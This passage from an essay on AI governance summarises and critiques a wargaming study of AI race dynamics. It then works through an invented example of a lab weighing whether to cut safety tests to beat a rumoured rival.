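People can also practise a decision in a game before they face it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. In each turn, every team chose its policies and research without knowing the others' choices, and could keep some actions secret. Whether the most advanced AI turned out to be safe usually depended on a roll of the dice.

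When all research was public, the company teams almost always raced. They told governments that safety mattered but often gave it low priority in private. Deception was common in most games. A team might sign a treaty limiting its research and then continue it in secret. Hurried negotiations near the end usually failed, and sometimes the side that was behind attacked to stop its rival from deploying its AI. Games went better when players built trust early or paused before developing the most advanced systems.

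These patterns are useful warnings but weak evidence of what real companies would do. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They designed the game to make companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that companies usually did. The game focused on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while in reality start-ups such as OpenAI produced many of the leading models.

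Role play adds further problems. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Even Americans had trouble switching between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. Players can therefore use a game like this to discover moves they hadn't thought of, but not to judge how likely a rival is to make them.

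### A worked decision: the rival three months ahead

Suppose an AI lab plans to launch its next model in 16 weeks, after eight weeks of safety tests. An investor tells the lab that a rival is three months ahead and will launch in three weeks. The lab's managers consider cutting five weeks of tests. (All the numbers here are invented.)

The managers could begin by imagining that another company had asked them for advice. Thinking more calmly, they might notice that the cut wouldn't let them catch up. If the rumour is right, they would launch in week 11 even with the cut, eight weeks after the rival. The cut changes who launches first only if the rival launches between weeks 11 and 16, so the rumoured date would have to be 8 to 13 weeks too early.

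They could then look up what happened after ten similar rumours. If the rival launched 8 to 13 weeks later than predicted in two of those cases, the cut would have about a 20% chance of putting the lab first. If launching first were worth an extra $1 billion, the cut would gain the lab $200 million on average.

The lab has to weigh that gain against the harm the tests might prevent. For an accident that would do $200 billion of damage, enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, the cut does more harm than good on average if it raises the chance of the accident by more than 0.1 percentage points. The lab would probably pay for only a small part of the damage, so it could still expect to gain financially from the cut.

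Next, the managers could hold two premortems, one imagining that the lab has cut the tests and its model has caused serious harm, and the other that it has kept the tests and lost its biggest customers. The testers should write down their reasons before any manager speaks. A review panel could then examine the rumour, with at least one member who believes it and one who doubts it. Finally, some staff could play the rival and decide how to respond to news that the lab had cut its tests. The laboratory race suggests that the rival might answer one unsafe move with another.

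| What the lab should find out | What would change the decision |
|---|---|
| Who started the rumour, and does anyone else have separate evidence? | If every report comes from the same investor, the lab should treat them as one report |
| Has the rival finished training its model, testing it or both? | If the rival still has months of testing to do, the cut could decide who launches first |
| What did the last five weeks of tests find in earlier models? | Serious faults are a reason to keep the tests. If they only repeated earlier results, the lab could drop them even without a rival |
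| How much would the lab lose by launching second? | If customers would return for its next model, it has little reason to hurry |
| Could it save time in another way? | More testers, or a release to a few customers first, might make the cut unnecessary |

Learning about the rival's progress could make the managers more reckless, since accurate information can make a close race more dangerous. Before they see the evidence, they should therefore write down what would change their minds. Otherwise they may find a new reason to continue when the old one no longer applies, as most scientists at Los Alamos did.

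No procedure can give the managers a reliable probability for an accident that has never happened. In this example, a safe cut and a harmful one differed by only 0.1 percentage points, which is far too small for a premortem or a game to detect. The managers also can't know what a secretive rival will do next, however good their sources are.

Managers also can't use a procedure to determine how much risk they may impose on people outside the company. That is a moral and political question, and the managers have a financial interest in the answer. An outside evaluator or a regulator could represent those people, but only if it had enough power to delay the launch.
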